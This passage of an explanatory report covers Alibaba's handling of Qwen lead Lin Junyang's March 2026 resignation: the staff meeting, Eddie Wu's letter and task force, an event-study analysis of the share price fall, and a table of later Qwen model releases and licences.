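Alibaba's executives first had to persuade their own researchers. About half a day after Lin's post, three of them met Tongyi Lab staff at the emergency meeting: group chief executive Eddie Wu, head of personnel Jiang Fang, and Zhou Jingren, to whom Lin reported. KrASIA puts the start at around noon, while Geopolitechs' translation of the same 36Kr report gives one o'clock. Alibaba published no transcript, so every account of the meeting comes from leaks of varying quality.

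### The meeting of 4 March

Liu Dayiheng, who led Qwen's work on reinforcement learning, and several colleagues spoke for the team. They asked about the plan to split Qwen up, Zhou Hao's arrival and the direction of future models. They also asked why the team was short of processors and hiring approvals.

Jiang answered the question about the split. "We are growing rapidly," she said, describing the change as a way to bring in more people and resources. The executives denied that internal politics had anything to do with it. Jiang apologized for how staff had found out about the plan, conceding that "we didn't communicate this organizational change well enough" and that management might have handled it badly. No executive offered to reconsider the plan in any of the accounts.

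The answers on computing power were weaker. Zhou Jingren blamed "historical reasons" for the gap between what customers could buy and what researchers could get. He said broader planning was under way but gave no details. According to Recode China AI, Wu apologised for poor communication about the shortage and insisted that Qwen had always been his first priority. According to unverified posts on X collected by VentureBeat, Wu also said he knew of no deliberate bottleneck.

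Both outlets report that Zhou Jingren said he too had sometimes been sidelined, which is surprising because he is the chief technology officer of the division that owns the computers. Few people below Wu could get more computers for Qwen if he couldn't.

The accounts differ on whether Lin might return. 36Kr wrote that the meeting settled nothing, while Recode China AI and VentureBeat reported that the personnel chief ruled it out. "We cannot put him on a pedestal," she said in VentureBeat's version, before asking the staff what they thought their own "cost" was. The two outlets may have drawn on the same leak, so their agreement is weak evidence. Still, her remark fits later events better than Willison's hopeful reading of Wu's attendance as a sign that Alibaba understood what it stood to lose.

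### Wu's letter

Wu wrote to Tongyi Lab's staff on 5 March. VentureBeat printed the fullest English text, which Alibaba supplied, and it runs to little more than a hundred words. Wu accepted Lin's resignation, thanked him, and said that Zhou Jingren would continue to lead the lab. He announced a "Foundation Model Task Force". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company adapts for many products.) Then he made three promises in a single sentence:

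- On open models, Alibaba was "continuing to uphold our open-source model strategy".
- On spending, it would "further scale up investment in AI research and development".
- On hiring, it would "accelerate the recruitment of top talent".

He gave no amounts or dates, and did not mention licences or say which sizes of model Alibaba would publish or how soon. The promise about open models made the headline of CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), but in the letter it is a subordinate clause before the promise about money. The promise about open models also commits Alibaba only to its existing strategy, which had always allowed it to keep flagship models private.

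The task force's three members were Wu, Zhou Jingren and someone named in the letter as "Fanyu". The Standard's *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chiefs exit*, a Reuters story, identifies the third member as Wu Zeming, the group's chief technology officer. Fanyu is presumably his work nickname, as such nicknames are common at Alibaba.

These three were to "coordinate group-wide resources", not train models themselves. This was the most useful part of the letter because it addressed the complaint staff had made the day before. Alibaba's shopping, cloud and consumer-app businesses all need processors, and the chief executive can move capacity from one business to another, whereas a lab director can only ask for a larger share.

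Wu also gained more direct control later in March. According to TMTPost's *高管花式退场，阿里AI不需要“一号位”* (roughly, "Alibaba's AI doesn't need a number one"), Alibaba put Tongyi Lab, the Qwen app and several other AI businesses into a new group called Alibaba Token Hub, which Wu ran himself. This made it easier to find resources for Qwen but gave its researchers less independence.

### The denial of a "collective resignation"

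Alibaba denied a mass exit late on 5 March, telling China Daily that the Qwen team "remains stable" (Li, 2026, *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM*). By the afternoon of 6 March, Yicai Global (2026) was also carrying the denial, along with statements that all products were running normally and that Alibaba would welcome top researchers from anywhere in the world. Some accounts date the denial to 9 March, but that is when *Alibaba Expands Qwen AI Push, Rejects 'Collective Resignation' Claims* (Lahiri, 2026) repeated it for American investors.

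The earlier date, 5 March, makes the denial less informative, because Alibaba could know who had resigned by then but could hardly know who was considering it. The company also didn't say how many people had left. The departures known by then may not have amounted to a "collective resignation", so the denial was probably accurate, but the loss could still have been serious.

Alibaba also told China Daily that it had never assessed the team on commercial measures such as daily active users. It said the team's goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This was a direct answer to Xinyu Yang of DeepSeek, who had accused Alibaba of judging its model researchers like the makers of a consumer app. Alibaba did not address LatePost's milder claim that executives kept weighing Qwen's value to the business, which could be true even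 if the team had no target for daily users.

### Who took over

Before he left, Lin led Qwen and, according to LatePost, had also been running its coding models since Hui Binyuan went to Meta in January. Wu did not name a replacement for either job in his letter.

Zhou Jingren ran Qwen temporarily, TMTPost reports, while also running the lab and serving as the cloud division's chief technology officer. He was a reassuring choice for anyone worried about open weights. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3* had called him the main decision-maker on open models well before the departures, when Qwen had 300 million downloads. That supports the insiders who credited him with the open-source policy in March, though they might have been playing down Lin's part. The article also reports that Alibaba launched ModelScope, a model-sharing site, in November 2022 with nearly 400 models from its research academy,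 so the company was giving models away before Qwen existed. None of this shows whether Zhou could make the daily technical choices that Lin had made while holding two other jobs.

Zhou Hao took over post-training from Yu Bowen. He had joined Alibaba in January, though KrASIA's *Alibaba hires DeepMind researcher for Qwen*, a brief item dated 5 March, could give the impression that he was recruited that week as a replacement. He spent a short time at Quark, another Alibaba unit, before moving to Tongyi Lab. He had previously worked at Meta for three years and at Google DeepMind for about four. He knew how a richer laboratory trained its models, but he had been at Alibaba for only two months or so when the team he was joining lost its leader. Lu describes him as a leader at Lin's level rather than a deputy.

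Liu's position is less clear. Both English versions of 36Kr's report say Liu was head of reinforcement learning, a part of post-training, in early March. Recode China AI describes Zhou Hao as leading reinforcement-learning research within post-training, so the two jobs overlapped, and none of the reports explains how they would divide the work. Alibaba announced no promotion for Liu that month. Still, Liu knew the team, had its trust, and was willing to question the chief executive in front of everyone.

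### Whether Qwen needed a Lin

The case that Qwen would carry on starts from how a company makes a large model. Different people collect and clean the text, keep thousands of processors running together, test designs on small models before training a large one, and handle the later training. A researcher who resigns takes away a good deal of judgement and memory, but the team's code, data and records of failed experiments stay on Alibaba's machines.

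Alibaba also had other staff who could do some of Qwen's work. Its cloud division's AI platform, PAI, had done most of Qwen's infrastructure work before the team began building its own infrastructure group, and PAI supported several of the lab's teams. The overlap between Qwen and other teams in the lab had caused friction while Lin was there, but it meant that more people knew how to do the work once he left. But Lu's source said that the output of Steven Hoi, whose team Alibaba had put in competition with Lin's, was "not ideal".

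An Alibaba insider told China Daily that Qwen had grown from a model project into a strategic one for the whole group, and that the group needed more leading researchers than it had. *Alibaba committed to AI advancement amid leadership shake up* (Li, 2026) reports this as the company-side explanation of why Lin's role changed. On this view, strengthening the team meant giving Lin a smaller role.

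A self-described Alibaba shareholder made the same case more warmly in *What's my take on Lin Junyang's departure?*, a post on an investment app. The writer thought Alibaba needed "talent density", a high proportion of first-rate people, more than it needed any one of them, and cited OpenAI, which had kept advancing after losing many of its founders. The writer also argued that a company with the "good soil" to produce Lin could produce others.

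The strongest part of this case is Alibaba's record of developing talent. Alibaba trained Lin, Yu and Hui, who all joined straight from university. But they took four to seven years to become people whom competitors wanted, and the conditions were unusual. A member of the lab told LatePost that before 2023 the Qwen team had developed with little attention from the company and few interruptions. The chief executive now supervises the project in person, so it will no longer be left alone in that way.

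The comparison with OpenAI is weaker. OpenAI's founders left over several years, which gave others time to take over their work. In 2023 nearly all of its employees threatened to leave at once, but they stayed when Altman returned. That history suggests a laboratory can survive losing a few famous people but not most of its researchers. In early March, nobody outside Alibaba knew how many would follow Lin.

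TMTPost published its commentary in June, under the tagline that AI geniuses are no longer a necessity for big companies. Its reasoning is about cost. Lin's self-contained team made decisions quickly but was rather cut off from the rest of Alibaba. That was fine while Qwen was one project among many. Once shopping, office software and the cloud business all depend on AI, a company whose divisions each build their own models pays for the same work several times over, and none of them can use what the others have learned. So the small kingdom gives way to an assembly line, even if some of its best people leave. (The writer is not cheerful about this, and complains that Alibaba's handovers keep turning into public scandals.)

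This is a convincing account of what Wu wanted, but thin evidence that it works. TMTPost points out that Alibaba's revenue from AI products reached 8.97 billion yuan in the quarter ending 31 March, the last of its financial year and the eleventh in a row of triple-digit growth. But Lin was there for two of that quarter's three months, and customers were mostly paying for models and services that dated from his time.

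Alibaba's competitors organised their model teams in different ways. ByteDance, which was ahead in the market, organises its main models by stage of training, much as Alibaba planned to. Tencent instead put both model training and infrastructure under one person, Yao Shunyu, in 2025. ByteDance also had many more researchers than Alibaba, which may explain its lead better than how it organises its teams.

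Wu himself promised to recruit top talent faster, which suggests that individuals still mattered. Alibaba could reasonably argue that it needed many excellent researchers and could not let the project depend on one of them. But that does not show that it could lose the person it already depended on without harming the project, at least for a while. According to the AI-generated summary that Caixin publishes with its profile of Lin, Alibaba Cloud employees expected some short-term harm to Qwen and thought the longer term would depend on whether the company kept investing.

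### Which promises anyone could check

The claims about appointments were the easiest to check. Zhou Jingren was supposed to go on leading the lab, but by June Alibaba had given him different work. Claims about hiring were also fairly easy to check, since well-known researchers tend to announce their moves, though a fair count has to subtract those who left. The same count, taken over a set period, would test the claim that the team was stable.

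Outsiders could only partly check Wu's promise to continue the open-source strategy. If Alibaba had published no new weights for a year, he would plainly have broken it, but after a partial retreat he could still have said that the strategy continued. Nobody outside the company could check the statement that Alibaba had never judged the team on daily users.

Investors mostly cannot measure spending on Qwen, because Alibaba reports product development spending for the whole group, and that total can rise while Qwen's budget falls. The firmest figure in circulation that week was a commitment, made before the letter, to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Investors could compare that with the accounts. But the money pays for data centres, and Qwen's researchers had complained on 4 March that Alibaba's data centres served customers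 first, so Alibaba could spend the full amount and leave the researchers as short of processors as before.

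## How much of the fall in Alibaba's shares came from the departures

Alibaba's shares fell about 3.6 percent in Hong Kong on 4 March and another 2.8 percent on 5 March. The wider market's decline accounts for roughly a quarter of the combined fall. The rest was specific to Alibaba, and the departures probably caused some of it. But investors had several other reasons to sell that week, and it is impossible to tell from prices alone how much each contributed.

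Most reports picked one main cause. ABC.AZ (2026), a business news site in Azerbaijan, blamed Lin's resignation and the doubts it raised about Alibaba's ability to compete with ByteDance and DeepSeek. Domain-b's *Alibaba’s Qwen AI division head becomes latest executive to leave this year* attributed much of the fall to the Iran war. The description that best fits the figures comes from *What's my take on Lin Junyang's departure?*, in which a shareholder mentioned both the departure and a worldwide fall in share prices, and thought Alibaba was under more pressure than other Chinese companies.

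The market had been falling for two days before Lin posted anything. On 2 March the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, was at one point down 2.5 percent, according to Trading Economics' *Hang Seng Tumbles to Finish at 6-Week Low* (2026). RTHK's *HK continues to feel war heat as Kospi plunges* (2026) reports that it lost another 1.1 percent on 3 March, while the Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers 30 large technology companies, lost 2.3 percent. South Korean shares fell 7.2 percent that day. Investors had reason to sell shares in almost any company, because they feared that the war would cause an energy shock, raise inflation and delay interest rate cuts, as *Hong Kong Stocks Tumble to Near 11-Week Low* (Husna, 2026) explained on the morning of 4 March.

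### Why the reported falls differ

Articles put Alibaba's fall on 4 March at 4 percent, 5.1 percent, or "up to" 4.5 or 5.3 percent. The figures differ because the share price moved all day, and each reporter compared the price at the time of writing with the previous day's close.

That close was about HK$134.8. It follows from ABC.AZ's report, which put the shares at HK$127.90 after a 5.1 percent fall. The day then went roughly like this:

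| Hong Kong time, 4 March | Alibaba | Hang Seng Index | Technology shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prices, about 09:25 | down over 2% | −1.2% | −1.2% |
| 11:04 | no figure | −2.6% | −1.5% |
| Near the day's low | −5.1% | almost −3% | no figure |
| Afternoon | −4% | −2.8% | no figure |
| Close | about −3.6% | −2.0% | about −1.0% |

The afternoon figures come from Pan and Chen. ABC.AZ published at 15:44 Hong Kong time, but the Alibaba price it gave was probably a few hours old. It reported the Hang Seng down almost 3 percent, which is close to the index's fall around noon. A headline carried with The Standard's *Wall St slips as AI concerns linger key economic data awaited* put that fall at more than 700 points, or at least 2.7 percent. A fall of "up to" 5.3 percent in Alibaba's shares would mean a low of about HK$127.60, while "up to" 4.5 percent would mean HK$128.70, which could be the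 low at the time of an earlier story.

The market recovered a little before the close. *Hang Seng Under Pressure at Finish* (Husna, 2026) reported that the Hang Seng finished down 518 points at 25,249, its lowest since mid-December. Alibaba also recovered, to about HK$129.90. The close is the better measure of how investors took the news, because by then they had had a full day to think about it. The low was only the price that the most anxious sellers accepted for a few minutes.

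Lin's post had been public for nine hours, yet Alibaba opened only about one percentage point further down than the market. According to Wallstreetcn's *The Hang Seng Index opened down 1.16%* (2026), Baidu and the chipmaker SMIC also opened more than 2 percent down, and the carmaker XPeng fell nearly 3 percent, though none of the three had just lost the head of its AI models. Either investors did not think the news mattered much, or many of them had not yet seen a short post in English on a site that the mainland blocks. Alibaba fell further during the morning, which fits the second explanation, but so did the rest of the market.

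### Subtracting the market

Economists use a method called an event study to separate a company's own news from the market's. They estimate how the share normally moves with an index, then subtract that normal movement from what the share did when the news came out. What remains is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = Alibaba's return − (α + β × index return)

Here β (beta) is how far the share usually moves when the index moves by 1 percent. A share with a β of 1.5 would normally fall 3 percent on a day when the index falls 2 percent. α (alpha) is the share's average daily drift when the index does not move at all. The simplest version sets α to 0 and β to 1, which makes the abnormal return just the gap between the share and the index. In rounded figures:

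| Date | Alibaba | Hang Seng | Gap, in points | Tech Index | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | −3.6% | −2.0% | −1.6 | −1.0% | −2.6 |
| 5 March | −2.8% | +0.3% | −3.1 | −0.7% | −2.1 |
| 6 March | +3.5% | +1.7% | +1.8 | +3.2% | +0.3 |
| First two days | −6.4% | −1.7% | −4.7 | −1.7% | −4.7 |
| All three days | −2.9% | 0.0% | −2.9 | +1.5% | −4.4 |

The totals are sums of the daily figures. Compounding the daily figures instead gives a two-day fall of 6.3 percent for Alibaba and a gap to the Tech Index of about 4.6 points. The two-day total is more certain than the split between the days, because Stock Analysis' *Alibaba Group Holding Limited (HKG:9988)* (2026) lists a closing price of HK$126.30 on 5 March, which is 6.3 percent below HK$134.8.

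The market explains more than half of Alibaba's first-day fall if measured by the Hang Seng, but little more than a quarter if measured by the Tech Index. The Hang Seng includes many banks, insurers and property companies, which did badly on 4 March. The insurer AIA, for example, lost 5 percent. Technology shares held up better, so the Tech Index is the fairer comparison for Alibaba. Pan and Chen, like most reports, compared Alibaba with the broad Hong Kong market, and so overstated how much of the fall the war explained.

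Both indexes lost 1.7 percent over two days, so by either one the market accounts for 1.7 percentage points of Alibaba's 6.4 percent fall.

Alibaba kept falling on the second day, 5 March, even though the Hang Seng was up 410 points early on and kept a small part of that gain. Alibaba confirmed Lin's exit and announced its task force that day, and *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (Pan and Chen, 2026) reported the news during Hong Kong trading hours. Investors who had hoped that Lin might stay now knew he would not. The letter came out the same day, so the fall in the shares counts against the view that it was reassuring.

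Alibaba's shares rose 3.5 percent on 6 March and the Tech Index rose 3.2 percent, so hardly any of Alibaba's rise can be attributed to relief at its denial of a "collective resignation" the evening before. Alibaba beat the broad index by 1.8 points, but that comparison is less useful because technology shares in general were recovering much faster than the rest of the market.

The Hang Seng Index was also due to add three companies after the close on 6 March, according to Stock News' *Hang Seng Index Quarterly Review Results Announced* (2026). Funds that track the index had to buy the new members, and would have sold a little of everything else, including Alibaba, to pay for them. About 101 million Alibaba shares traded that day, compared with an average of 81 million. If this selling affected Alibaba's share price at all, it probably held the price down slightly.

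### Whether a better beta changes the answer

Setting β to 1 is convenient, but a proper study would estimate it from several months of daily prices before the event, so that the event didn't affect the estimate.

Stock Analysis lists a β of 0.44 for Alibaba, but names no index to go with it. Share websites often calculate beta from several years of monthly prices, sometimes against an American index, so 0.44 is probably too low for Alibaba's daily movements against Hong Kong technology companies. On the bad days in February for which figures are given below, Alibaba fell by more than the indexes did. A β of 1.5 serves as a guess on the high side:

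| β | Two days, either index | Three days, Hang Seng | Three days, Tech Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | −5.7 points | −2.9 points | −3.6 points |
| 1 | −4.7 points | −2.9 points | −4.4 points |
| 1.5 | −3.9 points | −2.9 points | −5.2 points |

The index fell 1.7 percent over the two days. Multiplying that by 0.44 gives an expected fall of about 0.7 percent for Alibaba. The shares fell 6.4 percent, and the difference of 5.7 points is the top left figure.

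The two-day result doesn't depend much on β. For the market to explain the whole fall, β would have to be nearly 3.8, and no large company has a β that high. The war alone therefore can't explain the fall, unless it hurt Alibaba much more than other technology companies. The three-day results depend more on β because technology shares rebounded strongly on 6 March.

α makes almost no difference if it comes from a long enough period. Simply Wall St's *Alibaba Qwen AI Leaders Exit As Execution Risks Draw Investor Focus* reports that Alibaba's New York shares had gained 6.2 percent over the past year. Spread over some 250 trading days, that is a few hundredths of a percent a day, before subtracting whatever the market contributed.

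The gap to the index is slightly too small because Alibaba is a member of both indexes. When its shares fall, they pull the index down, and the event study treats part of Alibaba's own bad news as the market's. Dividing the gap by one minus Alibaba's weight in the index corrects for this. If the weight is 8 percent, the two-day gap to the Tech Index grows from 4.7 points to 5.1. Alibaba had a weight of 12.87 percent in another index, the HKEX Tech 100, according to a factsheet from the exchange operator, HKEX (2026). With that weight, the same gap would be 5.4 points. The correction increases the part of the fall specific to Alibaba, but not by enough to change the argument.

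### The gap in money

Alibaba had 19.1 billion issued shares, according to the data service etnet (2026). At HK$134.8 each, the company was worth about HK$2.57 trillion on the eve of the news. A gap of 4.6 or 4.7 percent is therefore about HK$120 billion, or $15 billion. The range of betas above gives HK$100 billion to HK$145 billion. Someone who looked only at 4 March and used the Hang Seng would get about HK$40 billion. (Stock Analysis shows a market value for 6 March about 8 percent lower than this share count implies, which would shrink all these figures by the same proportion.)

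If losing a few researchers cost Alibaba $15 billion, that would be three times what investors thought Lin's whole start-up was worth by November. Alibaba's loss could differ from Lin's market value, because it depends on how much the departures would hold back the businesses that rely on Qwen.

A rough calculation shows how long a delay investors would have had to expect to explain the gap. Alibaba was aiming to increase its cloud and AI businesses' outside revenue by more than 40 percent a year for five years, to 690 billion yuan, according to Stock News' *Morningstar Maintains Alibaba's Fair Value Estimate at HK$251*. A business growing at 40 percent a year that falls six months behind is about 15 percent smaller at every later date than it would have been. If these businesses made up 30 percent of Alibaba's value, a figure invented for this example, a lasting six-month delay would reduce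 the company's value by about 4.6 percent, almost exactly the gap.

So the fall was not absurdly large. Six months was also the low end of the delay the unnamed investor described to 36Kr. But the calculation assumes that the entire cloud business is delayed along with the model team and never catches up. Many cloud customers rent storage and ordinary computing, and would not notice if the next Qwen model came out late. If only half of the business were delayed, the loss would be 2.3 percent. On these numbers, only a quite pessimistic investor would attribute the whole gap to the departures.

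### Other reasons to sell Alibaba

Economic news from China was poor that week. Official figures cited in Husna's report on the 4 March close showed that manufacturing had shrunk for a second month. On 5 March China set its lowest growth target in decades, according to a Barron's summary on the Stock Analysis page, whose headline listed Alibaba and the carmaker NIO among the Chinese shares that fell. Alibaba still earns much of its money from Chinese shoppers, so a lower growth target would hurt it more than it would hurt a chipmaker or a bank with customers abroad. Some of the 5 March gap may therefore be due to this news.

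Selling by mainland investors may also explain part of the fall, if the record sales reported in Yahoo! Finance's *Mainland Traders Sell a Record $3.5 Billion of Hong Kong Stocks* came on 4 or 5 March. These investors usually soften falls, and a market commentary published by Interactive Brokers (2026) on 20 February attributed that day's losses partly to their absence over the Lunar New Year. But selling across the whole market would also lower the indexes, so it could explain the gap between Alibaba and the indexes only if mainland investors sold Alibaba more heavily than other technology shares.

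Talk of American limits on how many AI chips each Chinese company could buy is harder to account for, because its timing is uncertain. It could have affected the two-day gap only if investors learned of it between the Hong Kong close on 3 March and the close on 5 March. Such limits would hurt the biggest buyers most, including Alibaba. They would also hurt Tencent and Baidu, though, so comparing Alibaba with those two could remove much of the effect.

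Investors were also selling shares in other AI companies. MiniMax lost 9.6 percent on 4 March, the largest fall on Husna's list. If investors had thought that Qwen's trouble would mainly benefit its rivals, MiniMax should have done better than the market. This is weak evidence, because it is only one share and it had jumped 14.5 percent on 20 February, but it suggests that some investors were getting out of AI altogether.

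### The New York session

Lin posted at 11:11 a.m. New York time on 3 March, eight hours after the Hong Kong market closed. Alibaba's shares also trade in New York, where investors had nearly five hours to react before the close.

The right Hong Kong trading day for this calculation is 4 March. Because of the time difference, a database that dates the news 3 March would pair it with that day's Hong Kong session, which ended before Lin had said anything publicly.

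New York trading also offers a better test than Hong Kong trading. A researcher with minute-by-minute prices could compare Alibaba with other Chinese companies traded in New York just before and just after 11:11. The shorter the period, the less likely it is that other news, such as a growth target or a broker's report, also affected the price. If Alibaba's shares fell relative to the others within an hour, the departures would be a very likely cause. If they didn't fall relative to the others until Hong Kong opened, the case would be weaker, though American investors might have needed time to find out who Lin was.

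Simply Wall St gives a New York price of about $135.59. Each New York share represents eight Hong Kong shares, so this is roughly HK$132 per Hong Kong share, 2 percent below the last Hong Kong close before the post. If that was the price at the end of 3 March, the shares had already reached their Hong Kong opening level in New York. It could equally be the price a day later, when Wall Street opened higher on a report that Iran had secretly contacted the United States. A fall in the whole market could also have produced a drop of about 2 percent overnight.

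### How unusual the gap was

Alibaba's shares often move by several percent for minor reasons. The market bulletin *Market Updates* reported that they fell 2.5 percent to HK$155.60 on 13 February, when the Hang Seng fell 1.1 percent. On 20 February they fell 4.9 percent, according to commentary published by Interactive Brokers, while the Hang Seng fell 1.1 percent and the Tech Index 2.9 percent. Alibaba thus trailed the two indexes by 3.8 and 2.0 points on a day of good news about Qwen, which had helped with 130 million shopping orders over the holiday. The commentary warned against reading too much into a day of such light trading.

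Alibaba's shares fell 3.6 percent on 26 February, the same as their closing fall on 4 March. The Hong Kong news service AASTOCKS attributed the February fall to a cut in the brokerage Haitong International's forecast for Alibaba's quarterly profit. Apparently, either one broker's report can lower the shares as much in a day as the loss of Qwen's technical lead, or journalists tend to attribute a fall to whatever news is available. Both are probably true to some extent.

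The shares had been sliding for weeks. Between the close on 13 February and the close on 3 March, before Lin posted, Alibaba lost 13 percent and the Hang Seng only 3 percent, a gap of about 10 points in nine trading sessions. If the slide had continued at the same average pace, it would account for about half of the two-day gap in March. That isn't a reason to subtract half, because share prices don't normally slide at a predictable pace. Investors who expected a slide would sell at once. The earlier slide does show that something other than Lin's departure was making investors wary of Alibaba in particular. Fear of weak earnings is the obvious candidate.

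Whether a two-day gap of 4.7 points between Alibaba and the Tech Index is unusual depends on how large the daily gap usually is. If its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is 1.5 points, the typical gap over two days is 1.5 times the square root of 2, or 2.1 points, because good and bad days partly cancel. A gap of 4.7 points is about 2.2 times that, and chance alone would produce one at least as large, up or down, about once in 40 two-day periods. If the standard deviation is 2 points, chance would produce one about once in 10. Both standard deviations are assumptions. The few February days given here can't be used to estimate the real one, because they are days on which the shares fell enough to attract comment.

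The two-day period also looks questionable, because nobody fixed it in advance and it ends just before the rebound. Using the Hang Seng, the gap is 1.6 points after one day, 4.7 after two and 2.9 after three. The choice of period could therefore make the departures seem more or less important.

Event studies usually deal with this problem by averaging over many similar events. A study of 50 companies that had each lost a chief scientist would contain 50 different sets of unrelated news, and much of it would cancel out. That isn't possible here, with one company and one event. The result can rule out that Alibaba's shares merely fell with the market, and it makes it unlikely that the departures took, say, 10 percent off the company's value, unless good news offset the loss. It doesn't show which piece of bad news made the shares fall further than the market.

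A later fall shows how hard it is to attribute a drop in Alibaba's shares to a manager's departure. On 11 June the shares fell more than 5 percent when the company replaced the head of DingTalk. Securities Times reported both events in one headline, *钉钉换帅！阿里巴巴，股价跌超5%！* (roughly, "DingTalk changes its chief! Alibaba's shares fall more than 5%!"). DingTalk is a small part of Alibaba, so the size of that fall makes it easier to believe that other things also contributed to the one in March, although it could also mean that investors punish Alibaba whenever an important manager leaves.

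### The earnings fall on 20 March

Alibaba's results for the last quarter of 2025 provide a cleaner comparison, because investors could check them against forecasts. The company published them on 19 March in its *ANNOUNCEMENT OF THE DECEMBER QUARTER 2025 RESULTS* (2026). Analysts had forecast revenue growth of 3.8 percent, according to a preview on LexisNexis, but revenue grew by 2 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant’s Profit Fell 91% on AI Spending, Fair Value* (2026). Profit fell by 67 percent on the measure that AASTOCKS used, much worse than forecast.

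Alibaba's shares fell 6.3 percent the next day, from HK$132.00 to HK$123.70, according to AASTOCKS's *HSI Closes Down 223 Pts as BABA/ XIAOMI Subtract*. That was 5.4 points more than the Hang Seng, which lost 0.9 percent, and 3.8 points more than the Tech Index, which lost 2.5 percent. Tencent lost only 1 percent, and Meituan, JD.com and Baidu lost about 1.9 percent each. Xiaomi fell 8.6 percent on news of its own and pulled the Tech Index down, so the 3.8-point gap probably understates how badly Alibaba did compared with other tech stocks.

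The shares fell about as much in one day after the bad earnings as they had over 4 and 5 March combined. Relative to the Tech Index, the earlier fall was slightly larger. It seems more likely that some investors were already selling in early March because they expected the bad quarter than that the departures caused the whole earlier fall. If the departures did cause all of it, investors considered them at least as serious as a collapse in quarterly profit. That isn't impossible, since a lasting weakness in AI matters more to a company's value than one poor quarter, but few investors were talking about the departures in those terms.

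At the close on 19 March, just before the results, Alibaba was 2.1 percent below its 3 March level, while the Tech Index was 2.4 percent above. The gap was still 4.5 points, so Alibaba had not recovered its losses relative to other technology companies. If sellers had merely panicked on 4 and 5 March, bargain hunters would probably have closed some of the gap in two weeks. Against the Hang Seng, only about 1 point remained. The Tech Index is the better comparison, for the same reason as before, but other news during those two weeks could have kept the gap open.

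### What analysts thought the shares were worth

The research firm Morningstar publishes a "fair value" for each share it follows, an estimate of the share's worth based on the profits it expects the company to make. In November, Morningstar (2025) put Alibaba's fair value at HK$251, or $258 for a New York share. On 24 March, after the departures and the poor results, Stock News reported that Morningstar was keeping that figure. Morningstar thought investors were worrying too much about the short-term cost of AI and fast delivery, and giving too little weight to what AI might earn.

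Morningstar could have thought the departures were harmful and still left its fair value estimate unchanged. In November it had cut its profit forecasts for the three financial years to March 2028 by 5 to 7 percent without changing its fair value. The estimate depends mostly on what Alibaba earns in a normal year further ahead, so a six-month delay to Qwen might not change it, even though the delay would matter a good deal to a trader who planned to sell in April.

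Parts of Morningstar's argument nevertheless depended on what happened at Qwen. Morningstar had praised management's "strong execution capabilities", and Simply Wall St described the departures as a risk to Alibaba's ability to carry out its plans. Morningstar had also cited Qwen's more than 180,000 derivative models, over twice as many as the next model family had, as a reason for optimism about the cloud business. If developers had started to leave Qwen, that evidence would have weakened well before Alibaba's revenue did.

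Where the researchers went next should also have mattered to an analyst. If a team joins a competitor, Alibaba loses its skill and the competitor gains it, along with some knowledge of what Alibaba had tried. A researcher who starts a small company or takes a year off does less damage. On 4 and 5 March investors did not know which Lin would do, so a sensible share price would have included some chance of the worse outcome. The part of the fall due to that risk ought to have reversed once it became clear that he was not going to ByteDance, but by then so much else had happened to the shares that nobody could have seen the reversal in the price.

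The dispute over a few points also looks small beside the disagreement about what Alibaba as a whole is worth. The day before Lin's post, Morningstar thought the shares were worth HK$116 more than their price. The unexplained gap over the next two days was about HK$6. Investors who trusted Morningstar already thought the shares were badly underpriced, and the departures let them buy at a slightly lower price. For investors who doubted that Alibaba would ever earn much from AI, Lin's exit was another reason to doubt it.

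Google Finance's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd* listed the shares at HK$104.40 on 2 October, about 20 percent below their close on 6 March. The fall fits the doubters' view, but earnings, wars and trade policy could also have moved the price over those seven months. The change in price therefore doesn't show how much losing Lin hurt Alibaba or whether the company can do without him.

Shareholders and developers cared about different things. The share price reflects expected profits, so if Alibaba could earn more by keeping its best models private, its shares might rise on news that it would do so, which was what developers feared most.

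## Which Qwen models Alibaba released after March 2026, and on what terms

Alibaba kept publishing Qwen's weights after Lin left. Between April and early December 2026 it published at least six new models, and in August it released the weights of a top-tier "Max" model for the first time. But it put new conditions on the two largest of the six, and in November it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, only through its API.

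Alibaba did not abruptly stop releasing open models, as some people had feared it would. Fears of a partial retreat were partly right, although Alibaba had already pulled back in much the same way while Lin was there.

### The main releases

Most Qwen names include the model's size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active, or used for any one token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time.

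The dates of the open releases up to 14 August come from Qwen's list on GitHub. The largest Qwen3.5 model is listed there under 16 February, a day before Willison wrote about it. The table covers the main language models and leaves out models that handle only speech or images.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Weights published? | Wait after API launch | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Sept 2025 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
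| Sept 2025 | Qwen3-Max | about 1 trillion | No | – | – |
| 16 Feb 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | Yes | none | Apache 2.0 |
| 24 Feb | Three Qwen3.5 models | 27 to 122 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
| 2 March | Four Qwen3.5 models | 0.8 to 9 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
| 4 March | *Lin announces his exit* | | | | |
| about 1 April | Qwen3.5-Omni, Qwen3.6-Plus | not given | No | – | – |
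| 16 April | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 April | Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max | not given | No | – | – |
| 12 Aug | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4 trillion | Yes | 9 days | Qwen3.8-Max licence |
| 14 Aug | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 Aug | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | Yes | – | Qwen Community License |
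| 16 Nov | Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Not at launch | – | – |
| 4 Dec (reported) | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | Yes | – | Apache 2.0 |

### What Alibaba already kept private

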